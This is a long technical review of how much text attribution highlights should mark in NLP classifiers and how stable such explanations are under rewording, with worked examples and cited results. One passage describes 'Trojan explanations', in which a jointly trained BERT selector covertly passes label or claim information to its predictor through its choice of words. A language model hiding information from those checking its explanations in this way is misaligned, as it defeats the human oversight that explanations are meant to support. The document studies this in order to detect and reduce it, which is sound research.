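For very long texts, *MIL-BERT* (2026) uses one component to select parts of the document and another to predict the label from those parts, which also serve as the explanation. The size of the unit is therefore a decision about the classifier's design, since the second component can only combine evidence that the first has selected.

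## How much of a text should be highlighted for a reader?

Most attribution methods score every word, so someone has to decide where the highlight stops. The simplest rules mark a fixed number of words, a fixed share of the text, or every word whose score passes a threshold. They produce very different amounts on short and long texts:

| Rule | 12-word sentence | 600-word review |
|---|---|---|
| Top five words | 5 words (42%) | 5 words (0.8%) |
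| Top 10% of words | 1 or 2 words, depending on rounding | 60 words |
| Words scoring above 0.1 | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores, but often a smaller share |

Ten percent of the 12-word sentence "The staff were not helpful when we arrived late on Friday night" is 1.2 words. Rounding down leaves room for "not" or "helpful", while rounding up leaves room for both. According to *CREST* (2023), a system called SPECTRA rounds up, capping the highlight of an $n$-word text at $\lceil Bn \rceil$ words for a chosen share $B$. In the 600-word review, 10% is four or five sentences. A threshold on word scores adapts to the text, but it may mark nothing in a long review, where the scores tend to be smaller.

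The marked words can also be scattered or together. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) tried both the $k$ highest-scoring words and the unbroken span of $k$ words with the highest total score. A span is easier to read, but a 60-word span cannot cover both a complaint in the first paragraph of a long review and another in the last. They marked 10% of the words in clinical-trial abstracts, 30% in whole film reviews (where human highlights averaged 31%), and 20% in their other three datasets, including one of single sentences from film reviews. These sentences average 17 words and the whole reviews 728, so about 3 words are marked in a sentence and 218 in a review.

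### Penalising length during training

Another option is to build the limit into the classifier's training. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two recurrent networks together. A selector picks words from the text, and a predictor estimates the label from these words alone. Nobody tells the selector which words to pick. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty:

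$$\Omega(z) = \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here $z_t$ is 1 if the selector picks word $t$ and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the selected words. The second counts the switches between selected and unselected text, so it discourages gaps.

In the hotel review, selecting "not helpful" adds a penalty of $2\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2$, for two words and a switch at each end. Selecting "not" and "hour" adds $2\lambda_1 + 4\lambda_2$, because they are apart and each word has its own two switches. Selecting the whole second sentence adds $13\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$, with one switch because the sentence runs to the end of the text. A word is worth selecting only if it reduces the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty. The developer therefore sets a penalty per word instead of a fixed highlight length, and a long review with one clear complaint can get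 a short highlight.

The developer can't tell in advance what length a given penalty weight will produce, but later versions give more direct control. Jain and colleagues changed the first term to $\lambda_1 \max(0, \lVert z \rVert / L - d)$, where $L$ is the length of the text, so the length penalty is zero until the highlight exceeds a share $d$ of the text. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) describes a penalty that keeps the share close to a preset level. Penalties on length and gaps were still standard for such models when *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) came out.

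Lei and colleagues trained their model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects. They tested it on 994 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence by aspect. For smell, the selector picked 7% of the words, or about ten words of an average review, and 95% of them came from sentences about smell. With the same number of words, attention weights reached 88%. For appearance, the selector picked 14% of the words and 96% of them came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for attention, which picked 13%. These results show that the selector mostly picked words from relevant sentences, but not that ten words are enough, since a single word from a relevant sentence would score 100%.

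### Classifying from the highlight alone

Training a selector and a predictor together is difficult because a word is either in the highlight or out of it, which blocks the usual gradient calculation. Lei and colleagues got around this by sampling highlights at random during training, but the results can vary a lot between runs. Jain and colleagues' method, FRESH, trains the parts separately:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and use it to compute attribution scores.
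2. Turn the scores into highlights by one of the two rules above. A third model can learn to reproduce these highlights.
3. Train a new classifier that receives only the highlights.

Jain and colleagues call the highlights faithful by construction because the final classifier saw no other text. This holds even if the scores misrepresent the first classifier. Highlights that are too short can also be detected, because leaving out too much evidence lowers the final classifier's accuracy.

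The guarantee does not cover the selector, which has access to the whole text. Its choice of words can carry information that the words do not express. For example, it could mark a full stop in every negative review and a comma in every positive one. The predictor would then be right whenever the selector was, but the highlight would explain nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation and note that the position or number of selected words could also reveal the label. Highlighting a fixed share of each text at least prevents the length of the highlight from revealing the label.

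Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested whether this happens on the FEVER dataset, where the task is to decide whether a document supports or refutes a claim. The claim is essential, and a BERT classifier trained on the documents alone reached an accuracy of only 0.56. Holvoet then trained a BERT selector and predictor together, with a penalty for selecting any word of the claim. The pair reached a test accuracy of 0.80 while selecting 10% of the input and none of the claim. A separate BERT classifier trained on full inputs scored 0.49 on such highlights, no better than guessing. Some pairs trained without the penalty also reached 0.75 to 0.77 while selecting only 2 to 4% of the claim.

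The predictor must have received information about the claim through the selector's choices, although Holvoet found no clear code in them. The selector may have conveyed some of this information by choosing words in the document that match the claim. For the claim that Harris Jayaraj is Indian, one highlight consisted of "Harris", "Jayaraj", "Indian" and "Telugu". That highlight is less arbitrary than one that marks punctuation, but a reader still cannot tell from it what the claim was.

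As a remedy, Holvoet added a training term that keeps the predictor's output close to that of a classifier trained on full texts when both receive the same highlight. The average accuracy gap between the two fell from 0.21 to 0.08 with 10% highlights, and from 0.11 to 0.03 with 20% highlights. Holvoet attributes the problem to joint training, which FRESH avoids. But FRESH's highlights still come from a classifier that processed the whole text, so they could contain patterns that reveal its decision, a possibility Holvoet did not test.

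### A different length for each text

Some texts need more highlighted words than others, so a single share for a whole dataset doesn't suit every text. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) chose the length for each text separately, along with the scoring method and whether the words had to be adjacent. They masked each candidate highlight in turn and kept the one that changed the classifier's output most. The candidates came from six scoring methods and could be no longer than the usual fixed share, which was 10% or 20%. They increased the length in steps of 2% of the text, which made the search about seven times faster on long texts.

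The next table compares this procedure with the best fixed setting for each measure. The classifiers were BERT, SciBERT and RoBERTa. The scores are normalised so that higher is better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, fixed | Comprehensiveness, chosen per text | Sufficiency, fixed | Sufficiency, chosen per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
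| News items (AG) | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Clinical trials (Evidence Inference) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Comprehensiveness rose on all four datasets, but this is partly built in, because the procedure picks the highlight whose removal changes the output most.

Most of the gain also came from choosing the scoring method. Choosing only the length shortened the highlights from 20% to about 15 or 16% of the text on three datasets and from 10% to 7% on the clinical trials. Comprehensiveness changed by between −0.02 and +0.07, and sufficiency fell by 0.01 to 0.08. The classifier therefore depended on the shorter highlights about as much as on the longer ones, but the shorter ones were worse substitutes for the full text.

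The hotel review shows how this selection rule can cut a highlight too short. Because deleting "not" has a larger effect than deleting "not helpful", the rule selects "not", which gives a reader very little information. A low cap can cause the same problem. For the sentence "It's just incredibly dull", a fixed cap of 20% marked only "incredibly". When Chrysostomou and Aletras raised the cap to 40%, their method marked "incredibly dull".

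### Testing whether further words change the label

A highlight may be too short if adding a few more words from the text changes the classifier's decision. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, measure this with what they call soft stability. Let $f(R)$ be the label when the classifier receives only the highlight $R$, with all other words masked. The stability rate is

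$$\tau_r = \Pr\bigl[f(R') = f(R)\bigr]$$

where $R'$ is $R$ plus up to $r$ further words from the text, drawn at random with every possible set equally likely. An older criterion, hard stability, requires the label to survive every such addition. This is much harder to verify, because the number of possible additions grows so quickly.

Suppose the highlight for the hotel review is "helpful", the classifier labels this word alone as positive, and only adding "not" changes the label. The review has 18 other words, so with $r = 1$ there are 19 possibilities, including adding nothing. Of these, 18 leave the label unchanged, so the stability rate is 95%. With $r = 2$, 154 of 172 possibilities leave it unchanged, or 90%. The rate is high even though the highlight lacks the most important word and gives the wrong label for the review, so a stability rate is useful only if the highlight alone produces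 the label of the full text.

With that condition added, soft stability could determine how long a highlight should be. The highlight would be lengthened until it gives the original label and the stability rate reaches, for example, 90%. Unlike sufficiency, which tests the highlight only in isolation, this rule also tests whether nearby evidence could change the label. The rule should stop at the first length that qualifies, because the full text has no words left to add and is therefore always perfectly stable. The user still has to choose $r$ and the required rate.

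The calculation is affordable. To estimate the rate to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the number of random samples $N$ has to satisfy

$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With 150 samples, the error is at most 0.1 with 90% probability, whatever the length of the text. Testing ten candidate lengths would take about 1,500 runs of the classifier.

Jin and colleagues always highlighted the top 25% of tokens, rather than using the rate to choose a length. They compared scoring methods using a RoBERTa classifier on six sets of tweets. The methods were hard to tell apart on tweets, whereas on images all of them did better than random highlights. A length rule based on stability might therefore accept a poor highlight of a tweet as readily as a good one.

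### How much do people need?

All the criteria so far concern the classifier. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested how much text people need to guess the label. They built LimitedInk, a BERT-based select-then-classify model whose highlights can be set to any length, and trained five versions that selected 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of a text. They used 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly. For comparison, they made random highlights of the same lengths, partly in runs of adjacent words.

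Participants saw only the highlight. Dots replaced the other words, in rows of random length so that nobody could infer how long the review was. Each person guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence. Shen and colleagues recruited 200 crowdworkers and divided them into groups so that no one saw the same review twice. In the end, 110 people took part and completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each.

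With 10% of the review visible, people guessed the model's label with an accuracy of 0.61, compared with 0.63 for random words. For longer highlights, Shen and colleagues report F1 scores for each label:

| Share shown | Model's highlight, negative | Model's highlight, positive | Random words, negative | Random words, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
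| 40% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The model's highlights became clearly better than random words when they covered 30 to 40% of the text, and the improvement levelled off at about 40%. Short highlights fail partly because they can omit the context of a striking word. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a 20% highlight includes "life-affirming" but leaves out the "not" before it.

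It is safer to conclude that the 10% highlights were no more helpful than random words. The result does not show that random words are better. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but it is in how often people guessed "negative", not how often they were right. The standard deviations they report with it, 0.71 and 0.54, are also too large for answers coded as 1 and 2.

The 40% figure should not become a general rule either. By Jain and colleagues' count, reviews in this collection average 728 words, so 10% is about 73 words and 40% is about 290. In a 12-word sentence, 40% is only five words. The study covers one dataset and one model, and its participants had to use the highlight in place of the text. Someone who can read the whole review needs the highlight only as a guide to the evidence, as in the study by Zafar and colleagues, so a much shorter highlight may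 be enough.

### What readers infer from the colours

When a highlight uses shades of colour to show scores, its effect also depends on how people perceive the shades. The experiment by Schuff and colleagues with randomly coloured review sentences was the first of three. In the second, 25 German speakers rated words in sentences that they believed a fact-checking system had processed. In the third, 60 people rated English review sentences coloured by Integrated Gradients scores. Colour had by far the largest effect in the first experiment, but several irrelevant properties also shifted the ratings:

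- **Word length:** In English, the ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. In German, they levelled off at about 15 letters. Word length had an effect in all three experiments.
- **Sentence length:** With random colours, people gave the same shade a lower rating in a longer sentence, in both languages. Schuff and colleagues suggest that more coloured words make people reluctant to give any one of them a very high rating.
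- **Repeated exposure:** The English ratings kept rising over the 150 sentences. The German ratings stopped rising about halfway through.

The effect of sentence length is the most relevant to deciding how much to highlight. People seem to judge each word's colour against the other colours shown, and some participants wrote that they did. If so, also highlighting words in weak colours may change how important the most strongly coloured words appear, even though their scores stay the same. Highlighting in a single colour would avoid comparisons between shades, but Schuff and colleagues did not test this.

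The third experiment tested two corrections. Each person saw 50 sentences in the original colours, 50 in corrected colours and 50 with bar charts. To correct the colours, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the ratings from the first experiment, used it to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and made the colours of those words paler or stronger. The corrected colours removed the effect of repeated exposure but introduced a new distortion related to word length. The bar charts avoided the effect of word length, because every word's bar has the same width, but did not remove the effect of repeated exposure. Neither correction removed most of the other distortions.

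## What happens to an explanation when the same thing is said in other words?

Rewording a complaint can change which highlight suits it, even when the meaning and the classifier's treatment of it stay the same. Suppose the hotel guest had written "unhelpful" instead of "not helpful". Deleting "not" from the original review lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.45, because the remaining words praise the staff. Deleting "unhelpful" from the reworded review only removes the complaint. If the classifier treats the two wordings alike, that deletion lowers the probability by 0.20, as deleting the whole phrase "not helpful" did. The highest leave-one-out score then falls from 0.45 to 0.20.

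Researchers call an explanation stable if it changes little when the wording of the text changes but its meaning and label do not. To test stability, they usually replace some words, generate an explanation for each version and measure how similar the two explanations are. Low similarity is hard to interpret.

### Three causes of change

An explanation may change after rewording because the classifier uses different evidence in the new version. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) points out that a model can reach the same label in different ways, and that a faithful attribution method must then produce different scores. Neural classifiers are sensitive to small changes in wording, so this may happen often. In many experiments, researchers found different scores after rewording and blamed the attribution method without checking whether the classifier itself had responded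 differently.

Noise is another possible cause, since LIME and sampled Shapley values can differ between runs on the same text.

The comparison can also fail. If a guest replaces "rude" with "impolite", "rude" cannot appear in the new explanation. A program that looks for identical words counts "rude" as lost, even if "impolite" has the same rank and score that "rude" had.

Explaining the unchanged text several times helps separate these causes. Suppose that the top-five lists from repeated LIME runs on the hotel review have an average similarity of 0.80, and that the lists for the original and a reworded version have a similarity of 0.45. The rewording then accounts for the drop from 0.80 to 0.45, not the full drop from 1. If matching each new word to the word it replaced raises the similarity to 0.75, most of that drop came from the comparison counting the two as different words. Averaging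 each word's score over several runs reduces the noise.

Researchers can check any remaining difference between the explanations by deleting the matching passages from both versions and comparing how much the classifier's output changes. The passages should be whole phrases, because deleting only "not" from "not helpful" changes a review differently from deleting "unhelpful". If the output changes by different amounts, the classifier treats the two wordings differently, and an explanation that stayed the same would be wrong. A program that always highlighted the words on a fixed list of complaints would give very stable explanations that had nothing to do with the classifier.

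### One complaint or three

Scores can change a great deal even when the classifier follows exactly the same rule. Take a classifier that puts out 1 if a review contains any word from a list of negative words, and 0 otherwise. If the review contains $m$ of these words, the leave-one-out score of each is

$$s_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } m \geq 2 \end{cases}$$

If a text has two or more negative words, deleting one leaves another in place, so the output stays at 1. As in the refund example, Shapley values divide the credit equally, so each of the $m$ negative words gets $1/m$. The difference is that the output now rises when the first of these words is added instead of the last.

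Here are three versions of the hotel review, assuming that "rude", "surly" and "dismissive" are on the list:

- **Terse:** "Clean, quiet room. Rude staff."
- **Repetitive, one sentence:** "The room was clean and quiet. The staff were rude, surly and dismissive."
- **Repetitive, two sentences:** "The room was clean and quiet. The staff were rude. The porter was surly and the manager dismissive."

The table gives the score of each negative word and of each sentence that contains one:

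| Version | Word, leave-one-out | Word, Shapley | Sentence, leave-one-out | Sentence, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repetitive, one sentence | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Repetitive, two sentences | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |

Word scores fall when a guest complains more. Under leave-one-out, every word in both repetitive versions scores zero, including "the" and "room", so software that displays the top word has to pick one arbitrarily. Shapley values still identify the three negative words, but a fixed threshold of 0.1 would miss the negative words in a review with more than ten of them.

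Scoring whole sentences restores the full leave-one-out score only if all the negative words are in the same sentence. When the guest spreads them over two sentences, deleting either one leaves a complaint in the other, so both sentences score zero. Deleting all the suspected words together is a simple check for this redundancy, and in both repetitive versions it lowers the output from 1 to 0.

Real classifiers rarely follow such a strict rule, but the low leave-one-out scores of "helpful" and "waited" in the original hotel review are a weaker form of the same effect.

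### Measuring the similarity of two word lists

The choice of measure can decide whether an explanation looks stable. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, changed two words in a patient's description of heartburn, "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked". They then compared LIME's word lists for the two versions with several measures, on which 1 means identical:

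| Measure | What it compares | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index, weighted by LIME's scores | Shared words, with high-scoring words counting more | 0.90 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ | Shared words at each depth of the list, with the top counting most | 0.75 |
| Jaccard index | Number of shared words divided by the number of words in either list | 0.72 |
| Spearman's footrule | How many ranks each word has moved | 0.50 |
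| Kendall's tau distance | See below | 0.10 |

Kendall's tau normally counts the pairs of words that have changed order. The formula in this study instead counts the ranks at which the two lists have different words. If a new word enters at the top and pushes every other word down by one, all the ranks differ, and the similarity is zero even though the old words are still in the same order. With this measure, nearly every test in the study found an unstable explanation, a result that Burger, Walter and colleagues attribute mainly to noise in LIME.

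In their earlier work of 2023, Burger and colleagues set out what a suitable measure should do. Changes near the top of the list should count more than changes near the bottom, the size of the scores should matter, and the measure should work when the lists contain different words. They chose rank-biased overlap:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

Here $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ words of the two lists, and $k$ is the length of the lists. The comparison of the two top words gets half of the weight when $p = 0.5$ and a tenth when $p = 0.9$. The formula gives more weight to high ranks and can compare lists that contain different words, but it uses only the words' ranks, not their scores.

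Ranking words without showing their scores can make trivial changes look large. In another case from the 2025 study, a patient described headaches, and LIME gave the word "headaches" a score of 2.80. The next five words in the ranking scored between 0.21 and 0.30. After "pain" became "agony", "headaches" was still first, but "tried" fell from fourth place to ninth, even though its score only dropped from 0.25 to 0.14. A reader who saw the scores would conclude that, both before and after the change, "headaches" mattered and the other words hardly did.

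### Do tests with synonyms overstate instability?

Burger and colleagues showed in 2023 that replacing a few words with synonyms can reorder LIME's ranking of words while the label stays the same. In one example, a classifier predicted peptic ulcers from a patient's description that mentioned joint pain. Changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third place to eleventh without changing the prediction.

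A failure to match synonyms cannot explain this example, because "joint" appears in both versions. LIME's noise may explain part of it. Burger and colleagues also chose the replacements to change the explanation as much as possible, so the result doesn't show how much an explanation usually changes when people word the same thing differently.

Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, argue that a method is less stable if fewer word changes are enough to alter its explanation by a given amount. They give two altered versions of a short message about dogs and tennis. Changing four words reduced the similarity of the explanations to 26.5%, but changing only "play" to "toy" reduced it almost as much, to 28.9%. "Tennis" rose from seventh place to first, and its score from 0.04 to 3.04.

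This change is much larger than the one in the headache example, even though the word "tennis" is in both versions. The classifier may well have used different evidence. But the new text uses "toy" as a verb in "toy tennis", which is not English. Replacing words with their nearest synonyms often produces such phrases, so some of these tests measure how explanations change when text is damaged rather than paraphrased.

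Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, examined how much of the apparent instability comes from matching only identical words. The remedy is to give partial credit when a word has been replaced by a synonym. For the Jaccard index, this gives

$$J_W(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} \text{Syn}(a, M(a))}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $M(a)$ is the word in the new list that corresponds to $a$, and $\text{Syn}$ is their similarity in meaning, from 0 to 1. An unchanged word gets 1 and a word with no counterpart gets 0.

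In one example, LIME listed seven words from a patient's description of a rash. After the description was reworded, four of those words stayed on the list, while "worried", "really" and "sick" became "alarmed", "real" and "sickly". The two lists have ten different words between them, so the ordinary Jaccard index is 4/10, or 0.40. The new index also adds the similarity of each changed pair to the number of shared words. If each of the three pairs has a similarity of about 0.8, the new index is 6.4/10, or 0.64. Even perfect synonyms would only raise it to 0.70, because the denominator still counts both words of each pair.

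Burger applied this kind of correction to cases in which the classifier was DistilBERT and its label had not changed. A case counted as unstable if the similarity of the two explanations fell below a threshold. The table shows the average share of unstable cases over four thresholds, from 30 to 60%:

| Measure | Tweets, identical words | Tweets, synonyms matched | Symptoms, identical words | Symptoms, synonyms matched |
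|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 54% | 1% | 64% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 59% | 3% | 67% | 2% |
| Kendall's tau distance | 98% | 88% | 100% | 96% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ | 30% | 27% | 18% | 17% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.9$ | 9% | 0% | 9% | 3% |

With the Jaccard index, nearly all the instability disappears. But the correction can only raise the similarity, and its size depends on what counts as a synonym. The figures in the table use word embeddings, which tend to give even unrelated words some similarity, as is likely with Burger's example of "good" and "frog". With a thesaurus, where two words either count as synonyms or don't, the Jaccard figures were 34% for tweets and 28% for symptoms. Burger concludes that the choice between these methods is not particularly important, but it changes the Jaccard figure for tweets from 1% to 34%.

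The drop for the footrule is even less informative. Burger's formula divides the number of ranks a replaced word has moved by its similarity to the old word, so the result is zero whenever the replacement has the same rank as the old word, however dissimilar the two words are.

The correction may also make LIME look more stable than it is, because the replacements in these texts were the ones that most reduced the uncorrected similarity. Choosing words to reduce the corrected similarity would probably reveal more unstable cases.

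Tests that match only identical words can therefore overstate instability a great deal, but how much depends on the measure. Rank-biased overlap with $p = 0.5$ hardly changed, probably because it depends heavily on the top few words. The 2023 study also used rank-biased overlap, so its finding is not mainly due to unmatched synonyms.

### Six classifiers and 64,800 edited texts

Leave-one-out involves no random sampling, so it removes one source of noise. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it to compare two encoders (BERT and RoBERTa) with four decoders (Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion). They took 200 texts from each of three datasets (film-review sentences, news items and full film reviews) and made 18 edited versions of each text, using six kinds of edit at three levels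 of severity. Across the six models, this produced 64,800 cases.

They recorded how often the highest-scoring word changed:

| Edit | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| All edits | 47% | 12.5% |
| Deleting words | 83% | 20% |
| Shuffling nearby words | 69% | 22% |
| Replacing words with synonyms, or translating into German and back | About 3% | About 2% |

The remaining edits swapped or deleted letters. Only synonym replacement and back-translation preserve the meaning, and for these the two types of model hardly differed. The headline gap between 47% and 12.5% comes from text with altered letters, so it is not evidence that decoders' explanations are much more stable when someone rewords a text.

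The gap for damaged text may itself depend on the measure. Zhang and colleagues define the top word by its position $j$ in the text:

$$\text{top}(x) = \arg\max_{j} \bigl[P(\hat y \mid x) - P(\hat y \mid x_{-j})\bigr]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted label and $x_{-j}$ is the text without its $j$th word. We record a change whenever $\text{top}(x)$ differs from $\text{top}(\tilde x)$, where $\tilde x$ is the edited text. This solves the matching problem for one-to-one synonym replacement, because the new word has the same position as the old one, but deleting a word can shift the positions of the others. If the top word is "dreadful", the 40th word, and an edit deletes the 12th, "dreadful" becomes the 39th, and we record a change even if it is still the top word.

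In a 200-word review, the mildest deletion setting removes ten words. If the top word is equally likely to be anywhere in the review, it keeps its position in only about 9% of cases. So even if a classifier's top word never changed, it would appear to change about 91% of the time. The encoders' 83% could be mostly these false changes.

The decoders' 20% is too low to fit this explanation. Full film reviews make up a third of the texts and average more than 200 words, so false changes in them alone would bring the average to about 30%. Either the researchers' program compared the words rather than their positions, or the decoders' top words were usually near the beginning of the text.

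Tied scores could explain why the chosen words are in first position. When several words share the highest score, Zhang and colleagues choose the leftmost. If a decoder's probability for its label rounds to 1 whichever word is missing, every word scores zero and the first word is chosen. The same happens in the edited text, so the position is 1 both times and the formula records perfect stability, even though the scores don't show that any word matters more than another.

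Shifted word positions cannot account for the whole gap. Swapping two letters usually leaves every word in its place, yet the decoders' rate for letter edits was still 72 to 74% lower than the encoders'. Ties could also contribute, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how common they were. A second measure, the overlap between the top five words, was 0.85 to 0.89 for decoders and 0.60 to 0.62 for encoders. Ties could affect this measure too if they fill the list with the text's first five words.

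Zhang and colleagues also checked whether label changes were responsible. When they counted only the cases where the label stayed the same, the encoders' average remained at 47% and the decoders' rates fell slightly, to between 7.5 and 13.3%. But the encoders' labels were suspiciously constant. RoBERTa kept its label in 100.0% of cases on all three datasets, even though some edits deleted a fifth of the words. A very robust classifier might do this, but so would one that gives almost every text the same label. The researchers report neither the encoders' accuracy nor how their label layers were trained, so the second possibility can't be ruled out. If the encoders did give almost every text the same label, their top words were largely arbitrary.

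The low rates for back-translation are also puzzling. Translating a text into German and back should often change the number of words before the top word, which the formula would count as a change. Rates of 2 to 3% suggest that the translations were nearly identical to the originals or that the program compared words in some other way. Counting the words that changed would help settle which explanation is right.

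The smallest decoder is also at least 56 times as large as either encoder, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of model size and model type. They also ran LIME on 180 cases with BERT, where the top word changed 74% of the time, compared with 59% for leave-one-out. They conclude that the instability comes from the encoder rather than the explanation method. This experiment cannot support that conclusion because it included neither LIME runs on a decoder nor repeated runs on unchanged text.

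### What does cosine similarity measure?

Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, used SHAP and compared the whole set of scores instead of the top words. They treated the scores of a text as a vector $v$ and calculated the cosine similarity of two vectors:

$$\cos(v_1, v_2) = \frac{v_1 \cdot v_2}{\lVert v_1 \rVert\,\lVert v_2 \rVert}$$

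The similarity is 1 if the scores are in the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. Each word had a 20% chance of being replaced with a WordNet synonym. For BERT on the film-review sentences of SST-2, the average similarity was 0.1097 for the original test sentences and 0.0945 for the altered ones. It also fell in the other 11 comparisons, across three encoders, two datasets, and training and test texts.

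A cosine only has a clear meaning if the same coordinate stands for the same thing in both vectors. The coordinates could be positions in the text or words in a vocabulary, and the two choices can give opposite results. Suppose that "rude" and "impolite" each score 0.6, "staff" scores 0.1, and "the" and "were" score 0:

| Texts | Compared by position | Compared by word |
|---|---|---|
| "Rude staff" and "The staff were rude" | 0.03 | 1.00 |
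| "Rude staff" and "Impolite staff" | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Comparing explanations by position makes a change in word order look like a new explanation, and comparing them by word makes a synonym look like one. Sakib and colleagues do not state which method they used, but they padded all texts to a common length, which suggests they compared by position. If so, much of the score depends on whether important words happen to fall in the same positions in different sentences.

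The choice of pairs is a more serious problem for a test of rewording. Sakib and colleagues averaged the similarity of explanations over pairs of different texts with the same label, first among the originals and then among the altered texts. They never compared a text with its own altered version. The fall from 0.1097 to 0.0945 therefore shows that the explanations of different reviews became slightly less alike, not how much each explanation changed.

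In an extreme case, the average similarity within a group of explanations can stay the same even though every explanation has moved to a different word. Suppose a classifier relies only on the first word of every original text and only on the second word of every altered text. Compared by position, the explanations within each group are identical, so the average similarity is 1 both before and after the change.

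High similarity between the explanations of different reviews isn't clearly desirable. If one reviewer complains about the acting and another about the plot, a faithful method should highlight different words.

Some of the fall could also be noise. The study gave SHAP 100 evaluations per text, fewer than the words in an average IMDB review, and includes no repeated runs on the same text. Sakib and colleagues report a p-value of 0.021 for the fall on SST-2, but this does not show what caused it. DistilBERT's average similarity on the SST-2 test sentences fell from 0.0061 to 0.0047. They describe its explanations as more robust to the changes than those of the larger models, and the fall is small in absolute terms, but it is 23% of the original value, compared with 14% for BERT.

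A more direct test would align the corresponding words in each text and its paraphrase, compare their explanations, and then compare the differences with those between repeated SHAP runs on the original text.

### Locating the responsible message in a conversation

Larger units avoid part of the matching problem, because a message or paragraph keeps its place when someone rewords it. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, measured the effect of rewording on units of two sizes. Their model, built on the encoder ModernBERT-large, examines conversations between a user and a chatbot. It predicts whether the chatbot gave an unsafe answer, which of the user's messages, or turns, were responsible, and which spans of text within those turns. They paraphrased every user turn, kept the original labels for the evidence, and measured how well the model still found it:

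| Unit | F1 before | F1 after | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 61.9 | 46.9 | −15.0 (−21.5 to −8.9) |
| Span | 91.4 | 88.0 | −3.4 (−6.7 to 0.0) |

The larger unit was not more stable here. The turn score fell by about a quarter, while the span score hardly moved.

However, the two scores measure different things. The turn score measures whether the model picks the right turns, identified by number, from all the labelled user turns. The span score counts characters, but only in passages that the researchers had assessed, and nearly all of these characters seem to be evidence. Subramanian and colleagues also asked two language models to locate the evidence, and their span precision was 98% and 100%, although their turn precision was only 26% and 31%. A model that marks too much text therefore loses little on the span score.

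Another of their experiments shows how different the two scales are. They trained a version of the model only to detect unsafe conversations, so the parts that locate evidence were untrained. This version scored 6.8 for turns and 58.3 for spans. If we treat these scores as the floor, paraphrasing removed 27% of the full model's advantage for turns and 10% for spans. The difference between turns and spans is then smaller, but it remains.

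Subramanian and colleagues conclude that choosing between turns is more sensitive to wording than finding the evidence within a turn. The turn scores support the claim that choosing between turns is sensitive to wording. Their average rank correlation before and after paraphrasing was only 0.419, so the order of the turns changed, not just the number above the model's cut-off. Turns are matched by number, so a failure to recognise synonyms cannot explain this change. The model may have responded differently to the new wording, or the paraphrases may have weakened some of the evidence, in which case the original labels no longer fit.

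The experiment does not isolate the effect of unit size, because separate parts of the model predict turns and spans, each with its own training signal. A fairer comparison of fine and coarse units would add up the span predictions within each turn and check whether these totals are more stable than the turn predictions.

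## What do keyword lists and concept summaries show that highlights do not?

Keyword lists and concept summaries combine evidence from many texts. Unlike a highlight, they can show whether the classifier treats a word the same way in other reviews, and whether it responds to the same complaint when the wording changes.

### A word and its occurrences

Suppose a classifier reads the review "The staff were not helpful, but the price was not bad." Deleting the "not" before "helpful" lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.40, and deleting the "not" before "bad" raises it by 0.30. A highlight can mark one "not" and leave the other plain. By default, LIME removes both together and gives them one score. If the two effects add up, that score is 0.10, so the word looks unimportant although it matters in both places. LIME also has a setting that scores each position separately.

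A keyword list for a whole class merges occurrences from many texts, and its order depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose that "refund" appears in 2 of 1,000 negative reviews with a score of 0.50 each time, and "not" appears in 400 with a score of 0.10:

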